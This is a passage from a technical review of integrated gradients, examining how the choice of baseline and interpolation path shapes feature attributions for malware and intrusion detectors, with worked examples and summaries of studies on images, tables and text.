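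The axioms also concern the model's function, not the world it describes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists integrated gradients among the methods that give non-zero importance to suppressor variables, which are features with no statistical link to the label that help a model cancel noise in other features. Suppose harmless programs contain suspicious-looking strings in proportion to their size. A good detector might subtract a multiple of the file size from the string count, even if malware is no larger or smaller than other software. Size then gets a negative attribution. The attribution is faithful because the network does use size, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude from it that large files are less often malicious.

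Every uniqueness theorem assumes the baseline has already been chosen. Sarpong and Commey show how the baseline changes the attributions, using the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (½, ½). With the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ changes along the path, and the result is (0, 1). Both attributions satisfy all six axioms. The 2017 paper advises choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, but for photographs a black image and an image of random noise both qualify.

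## How the baseline changes the result

Sarpong and Commey sum up the choice of baseline as the question "Compared to what?" The attributions from integrated gradients explain the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

Changing the baseline can change the result even if both baselines have the same score. The detector x₁x₂ flags only programs that make two particular function calls. As shown earlier, the baseline (0, 0), a program that makes neither call, gives each call ½, and the baseline (1, 0), a program that makes only the first, gives all the credit to x₂. The baseline (0, 1), a program that makes only the second, gives all the credit to x₁. Each result is correct for its own comparison with a program that makes both calls. All three baselines score 0, so the 2017 advice to pick a baseline with a near-zero score doesn't help choose between them.

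### Features that match the baseline

A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a model that predicts a high risk for a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero. A black baseline likewise gives zero attribution to the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph.

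Integrated gradients gives no credit to a feature whose value equals its baseline value. This rule is central to the idea of a baseline, because a missing feature shouldn't get credit, but it causes trouble when the baseline value is itself informative. In security, the absence of something is often informative. Suppose x₁ records a suspicious function call, x₂ records a valid digital signature from the software's publisher, and the detector computes x₁(1 − x₂). It flags programs that make the call and have no signature. An unsigned program that makes the call is the input (1, 0), with a score of 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the missing signature gets no credit for that score, even though a signed program making the same call would score 0.

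With the baseline (0, 0), the path is (α, 0). Along this path, the slope for x₁ is 1 − x₂ = 1 and x₂ stays at 0, so the attributions are (1, 0). An analyst would see only the function call credited, although a valid signature would have reduced the score to 0.

With the baseline (0, 1), a signed program without the call, the path is (α, 1 − α). The slope for x₁ is now 1 − x₂ = α, which averages ½, and x₁ changes by 1, so its attribution is ½. The slope for x₂ is −x₁ = −α, which averages −½, and x₂ changes by −1, so the missing signature now has the same attribution as the call, ½.

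The same problem affects the thousands of yes-or-no features of the Android detector Drebin+, where a baseline of zeros hides every feature an app lacks. An analyst who wants to know which parts of an app look malicious can work with this, but a developer who suspects that the network reacts to something missing, such as a permission that most legitimate apps request, can't. A baseline of ones would reveal the missing features but hide those the app has. It would also represent an app that requests every permission and contains every network address on the list, which no real app does.

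When the baseline is an empty file, padding gets zero attribution. Padding can still be informative, because the network may have learned that short files are more often malicious.

### An empty file or a file of zero bytes

Demetrio and colleagues considered two baselines for MalConv: an empty file, which consists entirely of padding, and a file full of zero bytes. They wanted a baseline that had low entropy (little variety in its bytes) and produced no response from the network. Both files have low entropy, but only the empty file produced no response. MalConv scored the file of zero bytes as malware with 20% confidence, which is below the 50% threshold for labeling a file malicious but still changes the total that the attributions add up to.

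Suppose a program scores 0.95. Its attributions add up to about 0.95 with the empty file as baseline, but to 0.75 with the file of zero bytes, because that file itself scores 0.20. For a program that scores 0.10, the totals are 0.10 and −0.10. In the negative case, the attributions explain why the program looks less malicious than a file of zeros, so an analyst who read them as explaining a weak malware signal would get the direction wrong.

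The two baselines also differ in which positions can receive attribution. A 300,000-byte program leaves about 750,000 positions of padding in the one-megabyte version of MalConv. When the baseline is the file of zero bytes, each of these positions moves from the vector for byte 0 to the vector for padding, so some of the 0.75 may go to padding. The zero bytes in the program itself, such as the filler between its sections, receive no attribution.

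Demetrio and colleagues chose the empty file and show attributions only for that baseline, so their results don't show how another baseline would change the ranking of bytes. The empty file is a reasonable baseline for this network, but it may not be for others. No working program is empty, so the training data do little to determine an empty file's score, and a retrained MalConv might score it differently, which can be checked with a single run of the network.

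### What a vector of zeros stands for

The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the data are scaled before they reach the network. Developers often standardise flow statistics by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If flows last 10 seconds on average, a standardised duration of 0 stands for a 10-second flow, so a baseline of all zeros compares an alert with average traffic. If the developers instead rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, a duration of 0 stands for the shortest flow in the training data, and the same baseline compares the alert with an extreme case.

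When a classifier uses embeddings, "zero" can mean an embedding whose coordinates are all 0, which need not correspond to any byte, as well as an empty file or a file of zero bytes. Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero vector for text. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents complete unimportance. For their translation system, they set every vector to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence. One can check whether unimportant opcodes and bytes also have short vectors by measuring the learned vectors.

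*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) proposes a rule that removes the ambiguity when the path starts inside the network. The rule is to choose a baseline for the raw input, run it through the early layers, and start the path from the resulting values. The padding baseline for MalConv follows this rule because its starting vectors are the ones the network computes for an empty file. An all-zero embedding generally doesn't follow it, because no input produces that embedding.

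### Other choices of baseline

The table shows how other baselines divide the score of the unsigned program with the suspicious call. The mean and the average in the last row use an invented training set of ten programs: five signed and two unsigned without the call, and one signed and two unsigned with it.

| Baseline | Value (x₁, x₂) | Score of baseline | Function call | Missing signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
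| All zeros | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A signed benign program | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same program with a signature | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the ten programs | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| One random draw | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Nearest point with score 0.5 | (0.71, 0.29) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average over the ten programs | ten baselines | 0.20 on average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

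A mean baseline compares the program with the average of the training data. It makes absent features visible, because if 60% of programs have a permission, its value moves from 0.6 to 0 for a program without it. But no program has 0.3 of a function call, and the mean of many byte vectors is not the vector of any byte. The network's score for the mean program can also differ from the average of its scores for the individual programs. In the table, the mean program scores 0.12, while the ten programs average 0.20.

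A random baseline compares the input with noise. For photographs, this is a plausible way to represent the absence of objects, but the result depends on which values are drawn. With the draw in the table, the missing signature gets most of the attribution. Another draw, (0.2, 0.1), also scores 0.18 but reverses the two attributions. For flow statistics, drawing each value independently can also produce impossible combinations, such as a flow with no packets but many bytes.

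Sturmfels and colleagues describe three more variants for images.

- *The maximum-distance baseline* is the valid input furthest from the one being explained. For a binary vector, it turns every 0 into 1 and every 1 into 0, so no feature can match the baseline. The price is that the baseline contains full information about the input and can't represent its absence.
- *The blurred baseline* compares a photograph with an out-of-focus copy. It tends to favour fine detail, because a pixel similar to its neighbours barely changes when blurred. Blurring also assumes that neighbouring features are related, which isn't true of columns in a table. In a program, it would mix the vectors of unrelated instructions.
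- *The Gaussian baseline* adds random noise to the input itself, so it compares the input with slightly disturbed copies. For a linear model, the attribution of each feature is its weight times a random number with mean zero. Averaged over many draws, every feature's attribution approaches zero.

A maximum-entropy baseline is an input about which the classifier is undecided, with a score of 0.5 if there are two classes. It suits the question of what moved a file across the boundary between benign and malicious. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, include it among several baselines for explanations based on concepts such as colour or stripes, and say that the best baseline differs by application. However, many inputs can score 0.5, and they can give different attributions. For the unsigned program, the baseline (0.5, 0) gives attributions of (0.5, 0), while the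 baseline (1, 0.5) gives (0, 0.5).

This undecided baseline is consistent with the advice to choose a score near zero if the score is a logit, since a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Applying the same advice to the malware probability instead gives a baseline that the network confidently classifies as benign.

### Benign programs as baselines

A benign sample gives the most concrete comparison, such as why this program scores higher than a text editor. This baseline works best when each feature has a fixed meaning, as in permission vectors and flow statistics. It works poorly for raw bytes, because the byte at position 5,000 may belong to an instruction in one program and to an icon in another, so moving from one to the other doesn't remove anything meaningful. The attributions also depend on which benign program one picks.

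Using the nearest benign sample as the baseline reduces the number of differences to explain. The attributions then show what separates the file from the most similar harmless one, which is close to what an analyst might want to know. But the nearest sample may not be unique. Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) score 0 and differ from the unsigned program in one feature, but as baselines they give opposite attributions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively.

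The search must also be limited to real programs. If it allows any input that the network scores as benign, it may return an adversarial example, an input with small changes chosen to fool the network. Every unchanged byte matches the baseline, so integrated gradients attributes the entire difference in score to the few altered bytes. Those bytes might interest a developer looking for weaknesses, but they explain little about what makes the file malicious. Sundararajan and colleagues give the same warning for images. A small, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce a zero score for "elephant", but using the result as a baseline can leave artefacts in the attributions. They therefore ask that a baseline contain no signal at all, as well as score near zero.

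### Averaging over many baselines

Instead of settling on one baseline, one can average the attributions over many. Erion and colleagues developed this idea into expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues write as

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

E stands for the average over baselines x′ drawn from a chosen distribution D and over fractions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the version they recommend considering for supervised learning, D is the training data. The calculation has four steps:

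1. Draw a baseline x′ from the training data and a random fraction α.
2. Compute the gradient at the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to x.
3. Multiply the gradient for each feature by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
4. Repeat k times and average the results.

Each draw needs only one gradient, so 500 draws take as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients with 500 steps. But the estimate is noisier because it averages over baselines and positions at once. Sturmfels and colleagues found that it converged more slowly than integrated gradients for the same number of samples.

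In the limit, the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average score of the baselines. For the unsigned program in the table, this is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, divided into 0.45 and 0.35. The zero-attribution rule becomes weaker, because a feature gets zero from the baselines that share its value but can get a nonzero attribution from the others. For example, an absent permission can get a nonzero attribution if some of the training apps request it.

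The choice of D still matters. Suppose a detector is perfectly accurate, gives malware a score of 1 and benign programs a score of 0, and half the training data are malware. The attributions for a malicious file then sum to ½ if the baselines come from all the data, and to 1 if they come only from the benign half. Including malware baselines also shrinks the attributions of features that malicious programs share, since those features match many of the baselines. An analyst who wants to know how a file differs from normal software should average over benign programs only. Expected gradients can't solve the alignment problem with raw bytes, because it repeats the same byte-by-byte comparison with every program it samples.

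### Experiments on images and tables

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They took 1,000 images that it classified correctly, ranked the pixels with each baseline, and replaced the top-ranked pixels with either the image's average or a blurred version of the image. If a ranking is good, the logit of the correct class should fall quickly as pixels are replaced. Baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that the test may favour baselines that resemble its replacement values.

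Sturmfels and colleagues also replaced a whole square around the centre of the attributions. All baselines then performed about equally well, and only slightly better than random attributions. Objects usually sit near the middle of a photograph, so even random attributions tend to have their centre in the right place. Sturmfels and colleagues drew no conclusion about which baseline is best. They gave every method 500 samples, although a fixed baseline converges with fewer, and they noted that removing pixels creates images unlike the training data.

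Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test on five tabular datasets:

- 10,299 recordings of human movement, with 561 features
- 50,000 card transactions, with 30 features
- 1,993 US communities, with 100 features
- 4,601 emails, some of them spam, with 57 features
- 7,214 criminal defendants, with 11 features

The study computed integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a version of SHAP on networks with one hidden layer, and another version of SHAP on a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. It then replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the drop in F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases detected.

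The choice of baseline clearly affected the results of all four methods. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-average baselines did well overall, while uniform noise and maximum-distance baselines often did little or no better than a random control. No baseline was best in every case, and on the card transactions all performed about equally. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. Uniform noise does not preserve how the features vary together, and the maximum-distance baseline may be an outlier.

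The success of the constant baseline is consistent with this explanation. Haug and colleagues standardised their continuous features, so if the constant was zero, it was also the training mean. The result therefore doesn't support a baseline of zeros for features that haven't been standardised, such as binary permissions. The Gaussian result is harder to interpret. A single Gaussian draw multiplies the slopes near the input by random noise, so the resulting ranking may depend more on those slopes than on any comparison with missing information.

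Uniform noise did well as a baseline on photographs and badly on tabular data. The type of data may be the reason, but the tests also used different networks and replacement values, and the image test measured the score of the predicted class while the table test measured the accuracy of the labels. Together, the tests show that the baseline affects how features are ranked, but they don't establish a ranking of baselines that would hold for malware.

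### A neutral point near the input

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that the ideal baseline is the closest point to the input that lies on the boundary between the classes and within the range of the training data. They object to distant baselines because the path may then cross the boundary more than once. The gradients from each crossing add up, so the attributions mix information about several parts of the boundary.

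They find undecided points with a search that starts from an input of either class:

1. Compute the probability that the network gives to each class.
2. Pick a random training example of the class that currently has the lower probability.
3. Move towards it, with a larger step the further the probability is from 0.5.
4. Repeat until the probability is 0.5, within a set tolerance.

The user runs the search many times and takes the undecided point closest to the input. Moving towards training examples keeps the search near real data, but it doesn't guarantee finding the closest undecided point that exists.

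Morasso and colleagues tested the idea on four synthetic datasets. Three had two or three features, and the fourth consisted of 2,500 simulated brain images, in which 53 of 5,290 features carried information. In examples from these datasets, the baseline they recommend gave only positive attributions, while a distant or randomly chosen baseline gave both positive and negative ones. The all-positive result follows largely from geometry, though they treat it as an advantage. The shortest line from the boundary to the input runs in the direction of the gradient at the boundary. Each feature's change along that line therefore has the same sign as its slope at the boundary, and the product of the two is positive.

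The positive sign can be misleading. Suppose an intrusion detector has the logit 3x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the rate of failed logins and x₂ is the session length, both suitably scaled. At the input (1, 1), a baseline of zeros gives attributions of 3 and −1, which correctly show that a long session lowers the score. Using the closest undecided point, (0.4, 1.2), as the baseline gives 1.8 and 0.2. Session length now has a positive attribution because the session is shorter than the baseline's, and an analyst could easily conclude that long sessions raise suspicion. Morasso and colleagues recommend looking separately at the average slopes, which are 3 and −1 here, and that step is essential with this baseline.

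They acknowledge that they tested only integrated gradients and used only synthetic data. Their review also cites a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, in which black baselines performed poorly and baselines built from average image colours gave better attributions. This supports deriving the baseline from the data, but not their preference for the boundary.

### Work from 2026

Cui and Fan reject the near-zero rule. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in images and outputs the coordinates of a box around each one. DETR outputs boxes and class scores even for a black image, so the output for a black baseline is not near zero. They conclude that the input alone should determine the baseline, that users may choose any input as the baseline, and that the attributions then explain the difference between the two outputs. By this rule, a file of zero bytes is an acceptable baseline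 for MalConv, as long as the analyst remembers that the attributions explain a difference of 0.75, not 0.95.

This is a sound reading of completeness, which holds for any baseline. The near-zero rule is mainly a convenience that lets people read the attributions as parts of the score. But Cui and Fan's rule doesn't help choose between baselines. Neither does their evaluation of explanations, which measures the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in outputs. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the exact gap is zero with all three baselines, although the attributions are very different. Their experiments use only an all-zero baseline, so they don't show how much the choice matters.

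In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three variables that researchers use as a simple stand-in for weather. Because the system's equations are known, they could calculate, independently of the network, what a correct explanation should look like. They did this separately for plain gradients, for methods with a built-in baseline, such as gradient times input, and for methods whose users choose the baseline, such as integrated gradients and SHAP.

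A study of a forecasting network found that different groups of attribution methods are suited to different questions and don't approximate a single true explanation. Gradient times input and integrated gradients may therefore disagree because they make different comparisons, even if neither is in error. The network's explanations could also be furthest from the physical references where its forecasts were best. High test accuracy is thus weak evidence that a detector relies on the right features, and changing the baseline won't correct a network that has learned the wrong ones.

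### What to report for a security classifier

None of these experiments varied the baseline on a malware, vulnerability or intrusion detector. Haug and colleagues came closest, with spam and card-fraud data, but a network with one hidden layer and 57 email features has little in common with MalConv. Demetrio and colleagues compared the scores of two baselines but not the attributions. A simple experiment would be to compute attributions for the same few hundred files, using an empty file, a file of zero bytes and a sample of benign programs as baselines, and measure how much the top-ranked regions overlap.

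Sarpong and Commey argue that a study should state the assumptions behind its attributions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for doing so. For a security classifier, the minimum would be to report the baseline's exact value after preprocessing, the classifier's score for it, and whether that score is a probability or a logit. For a byte-level network, another team could repeat the calculation from "an empty file, padding value 256, malware probability 0.00" but not from "zeros".

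Haug and colleagues classify baselines by two properties that a study should also report. A static baseline is the same for every input, while a dynamic one, such as the nearest benign sample, changes with the input. Attributions for two files with different baselines explain different comparisons, so averaging them over a malware family requires care. A stochastic baseline, unlike a deterministic one, gives results that vary between runs, so a study that uses one should give the number of draws and show how much the top-ranked features change when it repeats them.

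## Points between the baseline and the input

With any baseline, most points on the path to the input do not correspond to any real input. For example, a point may contain 0.4 of a permission or a vector halfway between padding and a byte. The training data include no such off-distribution inputs and so do little to determine how the network responds to them.

Completeness still holds, because it depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the path, but the points in between affect how the total is divided. For example, if both features can only be 0 or 1, a detector that computes x₁x₂ gives every app the same score as one that computes x₁²x₂. For an app with both features and a baseline of zeros, the attributions for the first detector are (½, ½), as before. For the second, the slopes along the path are 2α² and α², which average ⅔ and ⅓. The attributions differ only because the detectors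 give different outputs at points between real apps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, say more generally that axioms such as completeness are desirable but may not be enough to produce a meaningful explanation.

### Three faults and how to detect them

The next function is an extreme case:

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₃ + 12x₁(1 − x₁)(x₁ − x₂)

The second term is 0 whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so every real app's score is x₃. On the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), however, the slopes are 12α(1 − α), −12α(1 − α) and 1, and integrated gradients gives (2, −2, 1). The two features that never affect a real app's score get the largest attributions in magnitude. These two attributions cancel, so the total is 1, which correctly matches the difference in score between the input and the baseline.

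*Off-distribution inputs.* One can detect these by measuring how far the points on the path are from real inputs. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, do this for text with the word-approximation error, the average distance from each interpolated vector to the nearest word vector in the vocabulary:

WAE = (1/m) × Σₖ min over v in V of dist(wᵏ, v)

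Here wᵏ is the k-th point on a word's path and V is the set of all word vectors. On movie-review sentences, the straight path had an error of 0.344 for the language model DistilBERT and 0.669 for RoBERTa. The error depends on the scale of the vectors, so it can be used to compare paths only within the same network. For MalConv, V would be the 257 entries of the lookup table. For a yes-or-no feature that changes from 0 to 1, the distance to the nearest valid value averages 0.25 along the path. Because the measure checks one word or byte at a time, it does not detect whether a sequence of real bytes forms a program.

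Gradients along the path can be noisy, meaning large in directions that have nothing to do with the change in score along the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan et al., 2021) shows this with a photograph of a bird and a black baseline. From α = 0.3 onwards, the score hardly changed along the path, but the gradient stayed large. The paper also reports that gradients at different points on the path tend to be similar, so their irrelevant parts accumulate instead of averaging out. Gradients are also large where points very close to the path have much higher or lower scores.

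Plotting the score along the path and comparing its slope with the size of the full gradient can reveal this fault. In the example with three features, the gradient at α = ½ is (3, −3, 1), but the score rises at a rate of only 1. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the path is about 0.13, so the two are almost perpendicular. A low cosine suggests an error but does not prove one, because a network can legitimately rely on features that move the score in opposite directions.

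Using too few steps causes the numerical error discussed earlier. The remedy is to check the sum and, if it is wrong, rerun the calculation with more steps. A correct sum rules out only gross numerical error. More steps wouldn't help in the example above, where (2, −2, 1) is already the exact answer.

### Features that constrain one another

Many malware detectors work on a table of properties extracted from each file. EMBER and BODMAS, two public datasets of Windows programs, group these properties into byte histograms, byte entropy, strings, header fields, sections, imported functions and data directories, which record the locations of structures such as the import table. The groups constrain one another. For example, the header records the number of sections, and the import table has to fit inside one of them. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program to hide its contents, raises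 the entropy, flattens the histogram and usually leaves few readable strings or imports.

Points on a straight path from the baseline to the input can violate constraints that every real file satisfies. The byte frequencies of a real file add up to 1, but 40% of the way from a baseline of zeros (α = 0.4), they add up to only 0.4. With a real program as the baseline, they add up to 1 along the whole path, but other relationships between features can still fail. Suppose one file contains only the byte 0 and another only the byte 255, so that both have an entropy of 0. Halfway between them, the histogram is split evenly between the two byte values, which implies an entropy of 1 bit per byte, but the entropy feature is still 0, which is impossible for a file with that histogram.

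Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, studied the same problem for SHAP. On EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, they found that the histogram, string and entropy feature groups were correlated with one another and, more weakly, with the section and header groups. On EMBER-2024, they measured how much information two feature groups together give about the label beyond what each gives alone. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were for pairs among data directories, headers, digital signatures and imports.

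Mohseni and colleagues' first lemma concerns interventional SHAP, which replaces missing features with values from other files. If the feature groups are dependent, these mixtures don't follow the distribution of real files. The lemma doesn't cover integrated gradients, which blends all features in the same proportion rather than swapping some, but the entropy example shows that the concern applies by analogy. The paper's evidence is weaker than its claim that unrealistic combinations are "the rule rather than the exception", because they measured dependence and did not count impossible combinations. A mixture of two files can be plausible even if mixtures in general are distributed differently from real files.

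The other three lemmas concern conditional SHAP, the version that credited unused variables in the diabetes model described earlier. It also divides a feature's credit equally among m redundant copies, and it can reverse the sign of an unused feature's credit when the dataset changes. These results do not apply to integrated gradients, which gives an unused feature zero credit and depends on the data distribution only through the trained network and the choice of baseline.

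When Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of 20 features, the originals lost 49.5% of their SHAP attribution in a tree-based detector, close to the predicted 50%. They describe the detector as fixed, but they explain the results by how the learning algorithm chooses among duplicates, which implies that they retrained it. A neural network retrained with duplicates might also divide its weights between a feature and its copy, and integrated gradients would then correctly give each a smaller attribution. The study doesn't test integrated gradients directly, because all its detectors were tree ensembles, on which the method can't run.

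### Paths shaped by the network

Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, tries to avoid noisy gradients by changing the order in which features move:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that have not yet reached their input values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes.
3. Move only those features towards their input values, and add each one's slope times its movement to its attribution.
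4. Repeat until every feature has reached its input value.

A path built this way can stray far from the straight line. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore offer a version with anchors, points on the straight line that the path must pass through. More anchors make off-distribution inputs less likely but bring back some of the noise. Each step also depends on the gradient from the previous one, so the steps for a single input can't run in parallel.

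Guided IG satisfies completeness but not linearity, because the path for an average of two networks generally differs from the paths for each. Small changes to the network can also change the path and greatly alter the attributions. For example, the detector that requires two function calls might have a small added term, so that it computes x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁. At the baseline (0, 0), x₂ has the smaller slope and moves first, while x₁ is still 0, so x₂ receives no credit. Guided IG gives (1.1, 0), compared with (0.6, 0.5) for the straight path. If the small term is 0.1x₂ instead, Guided IG gives (0, 1.1), and all the credit moves from one call to the other.

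*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) builds the path and the baseline together. It uses a reference example from another class, such as a benign file when explaining malware. Gradient descent changes the original input step by step so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer approach those of the reference. The intermediate inputs form the path, and the last one is the baseline. The attributions sum to the difference in output between the original input and this baseline.

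This method also gives up linearity, and it can violate implementation invariance because it uses an internal layer. Doubling one unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but alters the distances that determine the path. The endpoint could also be an adversarial example, since attackers make those by gradient descent on an input, and the 2017 paper warned against using them as baselines. Zhuo and Ge argue that their endpoint instead highlights the features that separate the two classes. They report better attributions than earlier methods on several image datasets, on maps of defects in silicon wafers and on a set of questions sorted by type.

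*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines a target path in terms of the network's predictions, from the predicted probabilities for the input to equal probability for every class. Taking the square root of each probability turns a prediction into a point on a sphere, and the target path is the shortest arc between the two points. If a two-class detector gives a file a 0.97 probability of being malware, the halfway target is about 0.79. The algorithm then changes the input in small steps so that the network's predictions approximately follow the target path.

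The final input may not reach equal probabilities, and completeness holds only relative to the input the algorithm reaches. FRInGe also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Martino and Tschiatschek found that versions without this smoothing scored worse on most of their measures. The penalty makes sense for photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but neighbouring columns in a table of permissions have no such relationship, and neighbouring bytes can belong to unrelated fields.

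### Paths shaped by the data

Another group of methods tries to keep every point on the path realistic. They train a generative model, a second network that learns to produce examples like the data, and draw the path through that model's internal coordinates. Enhanced IG uses a straight line in these coordinates, while Manifold IG uses a shortest curve, with length measured by how much the generated examples change along it. If the generative model doesn't reproduce the input and the baseline exactly, completeness applies to its reconstructions rather than to the originals. A version for malware would need a model that generates valid executables at every point on the path, and errors in that model would affect the explanation.

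*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Spectral IG, which builds a path from the baseline to the image without a second network. It treats the difference between the two as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to split it into simple patterns, ordered by size. The path adds the large patterns first, which tend to capture the image's overall structure, and then the small ones, which tend to capture fine texture and noise. An overlap setting controls how many patterns enter at once. A setting of 1 gives the ordinary straight line, and Kim and colleagues use 0.4.

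Spectral IG keeps completeness but loses symmetry preservation in its original form. For example, a patch of four pixels might have values 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, with a black baseline. The largest pattern alone gives about 1.17 and 0.72 in the top row and 0.72 and 0.45 in the bottom row. If the patterns enter strictly one after another, the two equal pixels in the top row take different values along the path and can get different attributions. The black pixel rises to 0.45 and then returns to 0, so it can get a non-zero attribution even though it matches the baseline. Kim and colleagues prove instead that rotating or mirroring the image rotates or mirrors the attributions if the network's output stays the same. That property has no obvious use for a list of permissions, where the same calculation could produce 1.17 of one permission and 0.45 of another that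 the app doesn't request.

### Reweighting the straight line

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight path and average the attributions over baselines sampled along it. They prove that this is the same as multiplying each gradient by a weight. With evenly spread baselines, the weight is α:

PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα

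The method does not satisfy ordinary completeness, because the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output along the path. But if the gradients have independent random noise at each point, the variance of the attributions falls to a third. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial noise to the gradients of three small functions, which gave variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339.

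The benefit largely disappears after accounting for the size of the attributions. The weights reduce the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.58 of its former value, but they also halve the attribution of a feature with a constant gradient, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the signal. The weighting also brings back some of the saturation problem, because it favours points near the input. In the earlier saturation example, where the output rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays flat, the attribution falls from 1 to 0.25. The method also does not address off-distribution inputs, because it uses the same points as ordinary integrated gradients.

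### Results on images

Kim and colleagues compared most of these methods on three image datasets, with three networks each, using a score called DiffID. They record the network's confidence as they add the top-ranked pixels to an image and again as they remove them, then subtract the area under the removal curve from the area under the addition curve. Higher scores are better. The table gives the results for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and how many of the nine combinations of dataset and network each method beat the straight path on. Blur IG, an earlier method, follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one.

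| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 | Better than straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 | – |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 | 6 of 9 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 | 6 of 9 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.191 | 3 of 9 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 | 2 of 9 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 | 8 of 9 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 9 of 9 |

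The two methods that use a generative model did about as well as the straight path, so keeping the points realistic brought no clear gain here. IG² did better than the straight path on ImageNet but much worse on flower photographs, where it scored 0.019 with ResNet18 against 0.177 for the straight path. Spectral IG had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations and took about 16% longer than ordinary integrated gradients. It also did best in a test that removed the top-ranked pixels and then retrained the network. Retraining reduces the problem of off-distribution images.

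Other choices affected the score as much as the path did. On 500 ImageNet images, Kim and colleagues found that replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the image raised the straight path's score from 0.156 to 0.304. That is higher than Guided IG's 0.254 with a black baseline, and 0.010 below Spectral IG with the same blurred baseline. Explaining the logit instead of the probability lowered Spectral IG's score by 0.13 on average, slightly more than its average lead over the straight path. So a single comparison with a black baseline overstates how much a better path can improve the score.

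Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe on six ImageNet networks against ten other methods. Its clearest gain was on a measure of whether the size of the attributions matches the change in confidence as pixels are added. FRInGe had the best average there on five of the six networks, and on ResNet-18 it scored 0.597 against 0.443 for the straight path. On the ordinary tests of adding and removing pixels, Blur IG did best among the existing methods. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this may be partly because the tests blur the image too. Under small changes to the input, FRInGe's attributions were more stable than integrated gradients' on only two of the six networks.

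### Text, bytes and yes-or-no features

Of the data types tested, text is the most like bytes and source code, because it also consists of separate symbols that a network represents as embeddings. Spectral IG did worse on text. Kim and colleagues tried it on movie reviews with four combinations of dataset and language model, and at its usual setting it scored below the straight path in three of them. On one dataset the score fell from 0.228 to 0.155. It matched the straight path only when the overlap setting made the two paths nearly the same. The large patterns in a table of embeddings apparently don't give a rough version of the sentence the way those in an image give a rough version of the image.

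Sanyal and Ren designed their path for text. It starts at the word being explained and moves towards the padding vector through the vectors of other words:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as the next anchor, preferring a word that needs little adjustment in the next step.
3. Adjust any coordinate of the anchor that falls outside the range between the current word and the padding, so that no coordinate turns back.
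4. Use the adjusted vector as a point on the path, and repeat from the anchor.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead places evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for a real word near each one.

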